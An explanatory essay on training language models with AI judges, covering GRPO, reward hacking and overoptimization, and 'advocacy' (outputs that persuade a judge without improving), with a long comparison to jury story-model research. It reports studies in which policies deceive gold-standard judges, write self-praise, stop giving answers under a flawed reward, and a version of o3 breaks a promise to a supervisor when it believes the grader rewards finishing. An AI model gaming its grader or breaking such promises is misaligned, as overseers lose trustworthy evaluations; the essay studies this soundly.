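# How AI models graded by reasoning judges may learn to persuade instead of improve

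## How a model is trained on a judge's verdict

Many AI language models learn partly from grades that another AI model gives their work. Suppose a model writes a short essay on why cities plant trees. A second model reads the essay and gives it 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. The training program then adjusts the first model slightly to make it more likely to write similar essays. After hundreds of rounds, on thousands of requests, the model's writing has shifted toward whatever earns high grades.

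Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and a numerical reward makes each attempt more or less likely to recur. The model being trained is called the policy. A judge, which may be a person or another model, grades the policy's answer, and the verdict is turned into a number that serves as the reward. The policy receives only this number, not a corrected answer to copy.

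### One training step

The 0-to-9 scale comes from an experiment at Meta and Yale by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. For each request their policy writes eight outputs, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The judge scores all eight. Say the scores are 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 1.2. The training program then computes for each output

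advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The essay with a 7 gets an advantage of about +1.6, the two with a 5 get zero, and the one with a 3 gets about −1.6. The program raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, within a limit on how far one step can move the policy. The effect of a 7 therefore depends on the other scores in the group. If the group had averaged 8, the same essay would have become less likely.

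This procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question. Training raised the share of questions on which most of the model's answers were right, but not the share on which at least one was. It mostly increased how often the model gave good answers that it could already produce.

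If all eight outputs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that request. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) treats the share of such groups as one measure of how useful a judge is for training. Liu and colleagues reduced ties by using the judge's expected score, which weights each possible grade by the probability the judge gives it, so that one output can get 6.8 and another 7.1. But dividing by the spread magnifies small differences. When the whole group lies between 6.8 and 7.1, an output that the judge only slightly prefers is reinforced as strongly as a clear winner would be in a more varied group.

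The advantage also applies equally to every word of the output. Training therefore makes the whole output more likely next time, whether the judge gave it the 7 for a sound argument or for a confident last sentence.

### People, programs and AI judges

The method that made this kind of training familiar, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relied on people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers for the policy to imitate. They then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that returns a single number, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the policy answered 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model, rather than people,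 scored the answers. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model also takes over the rating. In an early example, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), the developers wrote a short list of principles, and feedback from an AI model replaced human labels of harmful outputs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that developers could naturally use the previous generation of a model to judge the next one, in which case the judge would be the weaker of the two.

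Some tasks need no judge. A mathematics problem has a known answer, and code either passes its tests or fails them. These checks supply a ground truth that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute, while a learned reward is an approximation, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

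Nobody can write such a program for the essay about trees. Kenton and colleagues list other tasks like this: summaries of long documents, open-ended research, and questions that turn on value judgments. They remark that if ground truth existed for these tasks, developers would simply train on it. There is no sharp line, though, between tasks suited to a program and tasks suited to a model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that even for science and mathematics questions, a model that checks answers gave results 2.0% better on average than a purely rule-based checker.

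Developers often want to use both kinds of reward, but the mixture can unintentionally tilt toward the judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) documents Evon v3.3, an open model for Indian languages, and an unreleased branch that its developers trained using a judge. They tried a blend of 70% judged prompts and 30% program-checked ones. A pass-or-fail check often gives every answer in a group the same mark, so 35–49% of the checked groups provided no training signal and were dropped, while all the judged groups were kept. The actual mixture was therefore roughly 80% judged and 20% checked.

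### Judges that compare and judges that reason

A judge can score outputs one at a time or compare them in pairs. Comparing takes longer because eight outputs need only eight scores but make 28 pairs. When Liu and colleagues set each output's reward to the share of the other seven that it beat, training took about six times as long. Step 3.5 Flash's developers reduced the number of comparisons by comparing every output with one fixed reference. A judge's verdict on a pair may also flip when the two outputs swap places. In *J1*, a project at Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) countered this by rewarding their judge only when it picked the better response in both orders.

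The more important difference here is whether the judge reasons before giving a verdict. InstructGPT's reward model reads an output and returns a number. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first, and one of Liu and colleagues' judges wrote nearly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per output.

Developers can train that reasoning directly. Whitehouse and colleagues assembled 22,000 pairs of responses where they already knew which was better. For ordinary chat requests, they produced the worse response by having a model answer a distorted version of the request. The judge reasoned about each pair, picked a response, and earned a reward if it picked correctly. During training it learned to list criteria, draft its own reference answer and recheck whether the responses were right. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult pairs, the larger of their two judges scored 60.0%, against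 48.6% for the model it was trained from. Some of that gain must come from practice at judging rather than from reasoning itself.

Liu and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning, measuring how often it agreed with reference labels on which of two outputs was better. It agreed on 79.8% of pairs when it answered at once and 85.0% when it reasoned. After further training on such labels, it agreed on 90.0% without reasoning and 94.8% with it. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons on three standard tests and found that reasoning helped a good deal in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes hurt, in some cases because it led the judge to irrelevant considerations.

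This is a problem because the tasks that most need a judge tend to have the least that can be verified step by step. Law may be a partial exception, since *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that reasoning usually improved judges' accuracy on Chinese legal questions. But all of these are fixed tests, where the judge grades outputs that haven't been adapted to it, whereas a policy in training keeps adapting its outputs to the judge.

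Developers have still adopted such judges. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "model-based generative rewards", which come from a model that writes text, alongside rewards checked by a program. For research reports, Step 3.5 Flash's developers had a judge mark each item of a checklist as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. DeepSeek went furthest. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for tasks that are hard to verify, the company replaced reward models that return only a number with the model being trained, which judges outputs using written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities, and DeepSeek expects this to make the scoring more robust. But the model may overlook the same flaws when judging as when writing, and the report's argument for robustness does not address that.

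### Reward hacking

A judge's score stands in for quality, meaning how well an output does what the task asked. When the two differ, training follows the score. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through errors in the reward signal while the intended quality stalls or falls. This doesn't require any intent to cheat. When an output happens to benefit from an error in the judge, it scores above its group's average, and the next training step makes that output more likely.

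The training score alone cannot show whether the policy is improving, since it rises either way. The usual sign of a problem is that the training judge's score rises while an independent measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised the experiment that later work copies. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It served as a gold-standard judge, which is a stronger judge whose scores stand in for true quality. The OpenAI researchers had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the policy was not directly optimised against.

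The gold score first rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve

gold score = d (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Early on the α term dominates and optimisation pays. The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and beyond that point each further gain with the proxy costs true quality. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. A penalty for straying from the starting policy, a common safeguard, worked only like stopping early.

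Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a much larger gold-standard model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labeled comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

Training on AI judges that answer without reasoning first produces the same two curves. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most policies trained on such judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger training judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. The gold-standard judge can also be fooled. When policies were trained on reasoning judges, their gold-standard scores rose too, but the policies had found outputs that deceived both judges.

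Researchers can measure a policy's improvement more reliably when they know the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on competition-style mathematics but kept the known answers out of training. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The reward kept rising after the accuracy of the policy's answers had begun to fall. With known answers, developers could stop training when accuracy peaked, but they don't have such answers for the tasks on which they need a judge.

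Training on a judge can improve a model's work as well as teach it tricks. The judge-trained branch of Evon gained 13.2 points on a coding test and 8.8 on a broad knowledge test, both of which have checkable answers. The same training run, with the same judge, also lowered its scores by 24 to 38 points on tasks that ask for an exact phrase from a text, largely because the model had started putting the phrase inside a sentence.

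A reasoning judge weighs reasons for and against an output from the model being trained, and the output itself can supply some of those reasons. Training on the judge's verdicts could therefore teach the model to do better work, or to argue more persuasively for the work it does.

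## What advocacy is and why training might select it

Advocacy is any feature of an output that raises the judge's score without improving the output, by giving the judge reasons or impressions in the output's favour. For example, a confident closing sentence is advocacy if removing it would lower the score without making the output worse at its task, and if it had raised the score by making the judge think better of the output.

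Researchers can measure how advocacy affects the score. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) measures a feature's effect on a reward model's score as the average drop when someone deletes the feature and keeps every other character. Researchers need a separate check to see whether the deletion also lowers quality. The measured effect applies only to the judge tested, since a feature that sways one judge may not affect another. Advocacy can supply arguments that a reasoning judge then repeats in its own reasoning. The impression a response makes can still affect a reward model that only returns a number.

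Clearly explaining a correct answer is usually not advocacy, because most tasks ask for something a reader can follow and check. When a task asks only for a number, the distinction is less clear, because an explanation may persuade the judge without making the number more correct. But if the number is wrong, an explanation that shows every step should make the mistake easier for the judge to find. Clarity therefore helps correct answers and hurts wrong ones, while advocacy helps both.

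Flattery appeals to readers' feelings about themselves. A human rater may give an answer a higher mark because it opens by praising the question, even if they don't think the answer is any better. Flattery is harder to distinguish from advocacy when an output agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, because the agreement pleases the user and also makes the output seem correct to them.

Some judges also give longer outputs higher scores, regardless of what the extra text contains. If neutral padding raises the score as much as additional arguments do, the judge is responding to length. Persuasive answers don't have to be long. When Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average.

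Finally, an output may contain text that overrides the judge's instructions, for instance by posing as part of them. The judge then gives a high score without any evidence or argument that the output is good. Developers can try to filter out such text, but advocacy is harder to filter because it consists of ordinary claims and arguments, which good work also contains.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a policy rewrites a correct proof so that readers can see how each step follows from the one before. The judge's score rises, and the proof also gets better, because a proof is meant to be understood by its readers.

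Now suppose the policy rewrites a wrong proof to make it easier to believe. The edits may look much the same: smoother transitions, a summary, a remark that a certain step is standard. But the proof is still wrong, and if the remark is about the faulty step, it steers the judge away from the one place that needed checking. This is the plainest form of advocacy. The two rewrites can share most of their wording, so nobody can tell them apart by style alone.

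It is harder to tell whether a statement of confidence is advocacy. Telling a user that the model is 70% sure is useful if the model is right about 70% of the time when it says this. Checking that requires comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy across many outputs. If the policy claims near certainty whether or not it is right, and the judge rewards the claim, the claim is advocacy. A judge could also penalize honest doubt, and training would then remove something that made the outputs better.

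Self-praise in an output is a crude form of advocacy, because it gives the judge a favourable impression without contributing to the task. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as the reward. In some of the 60 runs, the model learned to declare its answers complete and worthy of full marks. But if the judge just copies a grade written in the output, the case is closer to breaking the judge's instructions than to persuading the judge.

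### Reward hacking without advocacy

A policy can also exploit a reward when there is no judge to persuade. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on legal questions from the LegalBench benchmark. They used GRPO, which compares each output with others in its group. The reward was a formula that did not include correctness. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, put the counts on a common scale, and added them with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

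During training, the model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%. The whole drop came from a fall in the share of outputs that gave a properly formatted answer, from 90% to 10.9%. The model was right on 65.7% of the questions it still answered, up from 55.6% before training, but it answered only about 35, too few to show much about its legal ability. Its outputs grew from an average of 107 words to 193, with about eleven times as many citations and legal terms.

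The paper's title calls this strategic abstention. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge a more mundane explanation. The training setup cut off every output at 256 tokens, the reward kept rising for lengths beyond that, and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. By the second half of training, outputs averaged 250 tokens, so many probably ran out of room before reaching an answer. A rerun with a higher limit would show whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is the best response to such a reward, but it depends on answers tending to come in shorter texts, because an essay that ends with an answer scores the same as an equally long and ornate essay that doesn't.

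Either way, reward rose while quality collapsed. This is reward hacking but not advocacy, because no judge formed an opinion of the text. The same text might become advocacy with a different judge. Sahoo and Shenk expect lay readers to see dense citations as a sign of authority, although they did not test this. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's outputs passed a format check, so only searching a database of real cases could have exposed an invented one.

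### How far verdicts can outrun the truth

For tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong, the judge-truth gap measures how much a judge overstates a policy's success. It is the share of outputs the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. The gap depends on two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The judge accepts

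accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

of all outputs. Subtracting accuracy gives the identity that Zhou uses:

judge-truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Here is the identity at work on 100 outputs, with invented numbers.

| | Correct | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
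| Before training | 60 | 30% | 10% | 54 + 12 = 66 | +6 |
| After learning advocacy | 60 | 80% | 5% | 57 + 32 = 89 | +29 |
| After learning to do better work | 80 | 30% | 10% | 72 + 6 = 78 | −2 |

The judge accepts more outputs after either kind of training, and in this example advocacy even looks like the greater success.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, because only wrong outputs can receive credit they don't deserve. If 60 of 100 outputs are correct, the gap reaches its maximum of 40 points when the judge accepts all 40 wrong outputs and every correct one. In the identity, this is a false-positive rate of 1 and a false-negative rate of 0. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, the gap cannot exceed 10 points.

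A small gap is therefore weak reassurance. With that 90% policy, the judge could accept every error and the gap would still be at most 10 points. Errors in opposite directions also cancel. At 50% accuracy, a judge that wrongly accepts 20% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones has a gap of zero. The false-positive rate is a better measure, but a rise in it doesn't prove advocacy, since flattery or text that breaks the judge's instructions would raise it too.

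### The selection argument

The argument that training selects advocacy assumes that features other than quality affect a judge's verdicts, that some of those features are easier to produce than quality, and that training reinforces whatever scores well.

Tests on fixed judges support the claim that verdicts respond to things other than quality. The earlier studies that Zhou reviews found that AI judges prefer longer and more agreeable answers, and that both people and preference models prefer convincingly written answers to correct ones. But the argument depends on errors that a policy can exploit through its own outputs. For example, a policy can't exploit a judge's preference for whichever of two outputs it reads first, because the policy doesn't choose the order.

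A feature is easy to learn here if the policy can make it common with little change to what it already does. Persuasion often seems easier to learn than quality, because a policy can reuse a confident closing sentence on almost any question but has to find a new correct proof for each theorem. Quality can be easier, though. Suppose a policy already solves a problem in three of its eight attempts, and the judge can tell which three. Training then only has to make those attempts more frequent, which is mostly what it did in the DeepSeekMath experiment. Persuasion is more likely to be easier when none of the attempts is good or the judge can't recognise the good ones.

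Zhou's results fit this pattern but don't establish it. On a factual test, the gap stayed slightly below zero. But the model was already right 89% of the time there, so the bound limited the gap to 11 points, and the test could have revealed little advocacy even if the policy had learned some.

The relative difficulty of persuading a judge and doing better work may also change during training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* found that adding another element of a rewarded kind raised a response's score less when the response already had a dozen. If other judges behave like this, the easiest tricks will earn less as the policy uses them more. Better work may then become the easier way to raise the score, or the policy may find another trick. None of these experiments directly compares the difficulty of persuading a judge with that of doing better work,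 so this is the weakest part of the argument.

The claim that training reinforces whatever scores well has a mathematical form. Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. Applied to a small step of training, it becomes

change in a feature's average level ≈ η × covariance of the feature with the reward

where η grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. The covariance is positive when outputs with the feature tend to score above average. Take a group of eight outputs with scores of 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and suppose that the top three and one of the 5s end with a confident sentence. Outputs with the sentence average 6 and the others average 4. The covariance is +0.5, and the sentence becomes more common.

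A sentence can become more common in training even if the judge ignores it and scores only the soundness of the argument, because it happened to appear in the sounder essays. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect in a simulation small enough to list every prompt and every possible action, where the change in a trait exactly equals its covariance with selection. A hitchhiking sentence is not advocacy, because removing it would not change the score. So when a persuasive style becomes more common in training, that does not prove that the judge rewarded persuasion. Testing for that requires removing the style and scoring the outputs again.

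The reward affects which behaviors spread during training. Zhou ran a control that used the same training method and data but rewarded matches with the known answer instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge-truth gap barely moved. With the judge's verdict as the reward, accuracy stayed flat while the judge's acceptance rate rose by 14 points. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four environments with deliberate loopholes, including a flawed proxy measure and a model that evaluated itself, and found that models often learned to exploit them without being told to. Because the researchers planted the loopholes, the result shows that models can find them but not how common they are in ordinary training.

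Training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy produces at least occasionally. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works but an agent sometimes does better to switch to a hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions in the earlier training text showed the switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to make it. When the text showed it too rarely, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing preference for the key. Persuasive writing is probably common enough for training to reinforce, because the text that language models learn from is full of it. In one run of the game, the agent learned to switch under a rule where it had never tried the hammer during training. A policy might also carry a persuasive habit over to tasks where that habit had never earned a reward.

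Chance also matters. Zhong's runs began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. Their outputs included self-praise, claims of human-like feelings, political loyalty, and strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that rates itself without any criteria is an extreme case. Still, the selection argument implies only that some score-raising feature will spread. Predicting that it will be advocacy requires knowing what the judge responds to and what the policy already tends to write.

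### A habit of persuasion or an aim to please

A policy can learn advocacy without having a good verdict as a goal or any information that a judge exists. It may write confident summaries out of habit, simply because training made outputs with such summaries more likely. It might instead have an aim, and predict what the judge will find convincing in order to write that. Any single output could be identical in both cases.

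Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking when it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their method changes the belief and watches the behaviour. They train one copy of a model on invented documents which state that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Then they compute

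grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

The conflict between what the grader wants and what users want matters. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might start writing comprehensions because it inferred that users wanted them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. In one test from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needs it to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

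*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect found in o3 did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the broader claim in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) that models now converge on reward-seeking. Meinke is a co-author of the o3 study.

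Meinke also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A simple program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, though it has no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, but it is behaving as intended. Advocacy is similarly distinct from trying to please the judge. A policy may have a strong habit of advocacy without any concept of a judge, and a policy that does aim to please the judge may write plainly when it expects the judge to check every step.

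The difference between a habit and an aim matters when the judge changes. A habit should persist for a while even if it no longer affects the score, whereas a policy with an aim should adapt as soon as it learns what the new judge rewards. Further training may also gradually remove a habit but leave an aim intact, changing only the policy's beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues raise the risk of an aim surviving in this way for alignment training in general. Their experiments varied coding style and honesty. They did not teach one copy of a model that its judge rewards confident prose and another that its judge rewards plain prose, though the method seems to allow it.

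Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because that strategy scores well across many environments. Thinking about the grader can help on any task, whereas a habit of citing cases helps only with legal questions. Persuasive writing falls between the two, because a confident summary suits almost any task that ends in prose but not one that a program checks. These arguments are still mostly qualitative, but *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) aims to make them testable with Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

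### The comparison with juries

A juror doesn't know what happened and must reach a verdict after hearing from lawyers who want a particular result. A reference-free judge, which is given the question and the output but no correct answer, is in much the same position. It must return a score, and its main evidence comes from a policy that training keeps moving toward higher scores. The policy is an interested party in that limited sense, whether it has an aim or only habits. If jurors rely on a good story, the first number they hear or a confident manner, AI judges may do so too, and a policy may learn to provide these things. These predictions rest on an analogy, so each one needs its own test, first on fixed judges and then in training.

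In a trial, each lawyer can attack the other's account and question the other's witnesses, but a judge in ordinary training sees only the policy's side. Comparing outputs in pairs doesn't change this, because neither output responds to the other. Debate training does add an opponent, but for training without one, jury studies in which both sides spoke may understate how far a judge can be swayed.

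A policy in training does something close to replaying one case thousands of times before the same jury and keeping whatever worked, which no lawyer can do. With that much repetition, an effect that shifts a few verdicts in a jury experiment could grow large. The policy could also find errors specific to its judge that no lawyer would think to exploit and that jury research cannot predict.

A defence lawyer cannot change what a client did, but a policy produces the work it argues for, so it can also win by doing better work. The comparison with a lawyer therefore fits best where the policy can no longer easily improve its answers.

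AI judges learned from human writing and often from human ratings, so they may have picked up human habits of judgment. Unlike jurors, though, they don't sit through weeks of testimony or watch a witness's face. They can also sometimes work out the answer themselves, which a juror can't do for an event that only the witnesses saw.

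## How jurors turn evidence into a story

A juror in a criminal trial may hear days of evidence, rarely in chronological order, from witnesses who each saw only part of what happened. Sometimes no witness saw the crucial moment, and the rules of evidence often keep out information about motives. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the story model, in which jurors cope by working the evidence into a causal story and choosing the verdict that fits it best. If AI judges do something similar, a policy could raise its score by giving the judge a finished story.

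### From evidence to verdict

*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) divides a juror's decision into three stages. First, the juror builds a story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and expectations about what a story needs. A story about human action should have an event that sets things off, a goal, an action and its consequences. Suppose witnesses testify that two men quarrelled in a bar and that an hour later one fatally stabbed the other in the car park. If nobody testifies about what happened during that hour, a juror may infer that the defendant went to fetch a knife, or that he was trying to get home. The same testimony can therefore support a story of planned killing or one of self-defence.

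In the second stage, the juror learns what the possible verdicts mean. The trial judge explains them once, in abstract language, at the end of the trial. Pennington and Hastie suggest that jurors remember each verdict as a list of features: who did it, in what state of mind, under what circumstances, and by what actions.

Jurors' own ideas about crime can distort this learning. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington note that many jurors associate kidnapping with a stolen child and a ransom note, and that other kinds of kidnapping lead to fewer convictions. In a case about a fatal fight, the instructions required a person claiming self-defence to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors often wrongly took this to mean that the defendant should never have been at the scene. An AI judge's grading instructions correspond to the trial judge's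 explanation, and a policy could interfere with this stage by inventing its own grading rules.

In the third stage, the juror matches the story to a verdict. A juror might have to decide whether being "pinned against a wall" in the story counts as "unable to escape" in the definition of self-defence. If the story leaves any required feature of the crime in reasonable doubt, the juror should find the defendant not guilty. An AI judge scoring an output from 0 to 9 has no such default, so its doubts need not lower the score.

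### What makes a story convincing

Hastie and Pennington list five things that affect a juror's confidence in a story. Coverage is how much of the evidence from credible witnesses the story explains. Completeness is whether the story has all its parts, including a motive. A consistent story doesn't contradict itself, and a plausible one resembles events the juror knows about or can imagine. A story is unique if the juror has no other coherent story in mind.

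A juror is less confident in a story, and therefore in the verdict, when the story falls short on coverage, completeness, consistency or plausibility. Lack of uniqueness also lowers confidence, because a second coherent story makes the juror less sure of the first even though the first hasn't changed. Confidence also depends on how closely the story fits the chosen verdict.

A false story can be complete and consistent, perhaps more so than a true one, because its inventor can leave out the loose ends that real events tend to have. Checking whether a story is plausible gives jurors some protection against false stories, but what seems plausible depends on their experience. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) gives the example of O.J. Simpson's murder trial, where the defence argued that a racist detective had planted evidence. Hastie speculates that Black Americans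 found this story easier to construct and believe because they knew of many more cases of police misconduct than white Americans did.

Coverage should tie the story to the evidence, but it is a weak check when the storyteller also supplies the evidence. A reference-free judge often has little information about how an output was produced beyond the output itself. A policy can therefore select which evidence to include and write an account that covers all of it.

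Hastie and Pennington also conclude that jurors are swayed by a story's consistency and plausibility but give too little weight to the credibility of its sources and the strength of the inferences behind it. They advise trial judges to give jurors guidance on both. An AI judge would make the equivalent mistake if it overlooked that the account comes from the model whose work it is grading.

### Evidence that stories affect verdicts

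In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) asked people from jury pools to decide individually on a verdict in a simulated murder case. In interviews, these mock jurors summarised the evidence as stories rather than as lists of arguments for and against. People who chose different verdicts had built different stories, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts or in how strictly they matched story to verdict. This suggests that the disagreement arose when they built their stories.

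But the interviews may have prompted people to tell stories. Pennington and Hastie therefore gave other participants a memory test after they had reached a verdict. They were more likely to recognise sentences from the story behind their own verdict than from the stories behind verdicts they had rejected. They were also more likely to mistakenly recognise sentences they had never heard if those sentences belonged to the story behind their own verdict. This suggests that people construct stories without prompting, but they could still have picked a verdict first and made up a story to justify it.

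To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie changed how easy each side's story was to build. They described the experiment in 1987 and published it in full in 1988. They had 130 students listen to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence. Each side's evidence came either in story order, which followed the order of the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the trial. The students then chose between guilty of murder and not guilty. The table shows the share who chose guilty.

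| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same evidence, so the difference between the 31% and 78% conviction rates came from the order of the evidence. Putting one side's evidence in story order shifted verdicts toward that side by 15 to 32 percentage points. When both sides used the same order, about 60% convicted, whichever order it was. With roughly 32 students in each group, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to attribute to chance.

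One result fits the theory less well. Students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and they took it as a sign that the strength of the competing story matters. But if a story's uniqueness raises confidence, two good stories should have left students less sure.

Hastie later reported two unpublished results. When an opening statement set out the prosecution's story, 75% of mock jurors convicted, compared with 40% when it set out the defence's. This result may be the closest parallel to a policy describing its own work to the judge. In the other result, conviction rates were 48–54% when the defence offered a weak story and 42–45% when it offered none. Hastie concludes in the main text that a weak story is worse than none, but notes in a footnote that the difference was not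 statistically reliable.

### One judgment at the end or many along the way

In experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easy a story was to build. This affected both the verdicts and the influence of evidence about a witness's credibility. Participants in every condition remembered the evidence equally well, so differences in memory did not explain the differences in verdicts.

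The same series compared two ways of asking for a judgment. When participants gave one judgment at the end of the case, their decisions followed the story model. When they gave a judgment after each block of evidence, their decisions followed a running adjustment instead. In a simple version, each new item moves the judgment part of the way toward what that item suggests:

new judgment = old judgment + weight × (what the item suggests − old judgment)

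For example, a juror might put the likelihood of guilt at 60 out of 100. The next witness's testimony suggests 90, and the juror gives it a weight of 0.2, so the judgment rises by 0.2 × 30, to 66. If the next item has the same weight but suggests only 40, the judgment falls by 0.2 × 26, to about 61. Each item counts separately, whether or not it fits into a story with the others. Under this rule, adding weak arguments can weaken a case, because any item less favourable than the current judgment lowers it.

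Whether people judge by story therefore depends partly on how they are asked to judge. A developer can decide whether an AI judge gives one overall score or marks parts of an output separately, for instance with a checklist.

### Limits and rival theories

Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from criminal cases. They had not studied extremely violent crimes or cases with racial or political overtones, and a few of their mock jurors didn't carry out every step of the model. Hastie later asked 20 students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, three worked through the legal requirements, and two did neither. Only one student fully considered every requirement in the instructions.

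*How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) also found large differences between people. Some used only the evidence that fit a single story, and they tended to reach more extreme verdicts and feel very certain of them. Others compared several possible stories with the evidence. AI judges may differ in the same way, so a result for one judge may not hold for another.

Bornstein and Greene's review *Jury Decision Making* notes that it is usually hard to know whether a jury reached the right verdict. So the order experiment shows that presentation can change verdicts, but not that it makes them less accurate. With AI judges, researchers can test accuracy directly by using questions with known answers.

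Other psychologists describe jurors' decisions with algebraic models, in which each piece of evidence has a value and a weight and the juror combines them into an overall judgment. Some models follow the rules of probability, while others take a weighted average. Hastie reports that averaging has described jurors better. Hastie considers these formulas useful summaries of the overall judgment, but thinks they leave out how people understand the evidence. The story model implies that the weight of one statement depends on the others. For example, testimony that the defendant bought a knife matters more if the story has an unexplained hour that the purchase could fill.

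Coherence-based reasoning is closer to the story model, but the evidence and the conclusion influence each other. As the evidence leads people to favor a conclusion, they give more weight to facts that fit it and explain away those that don't. If jurors reason this way, the side whose evidence comes first might gain a lasting advantage by shaping how they understand the rest.

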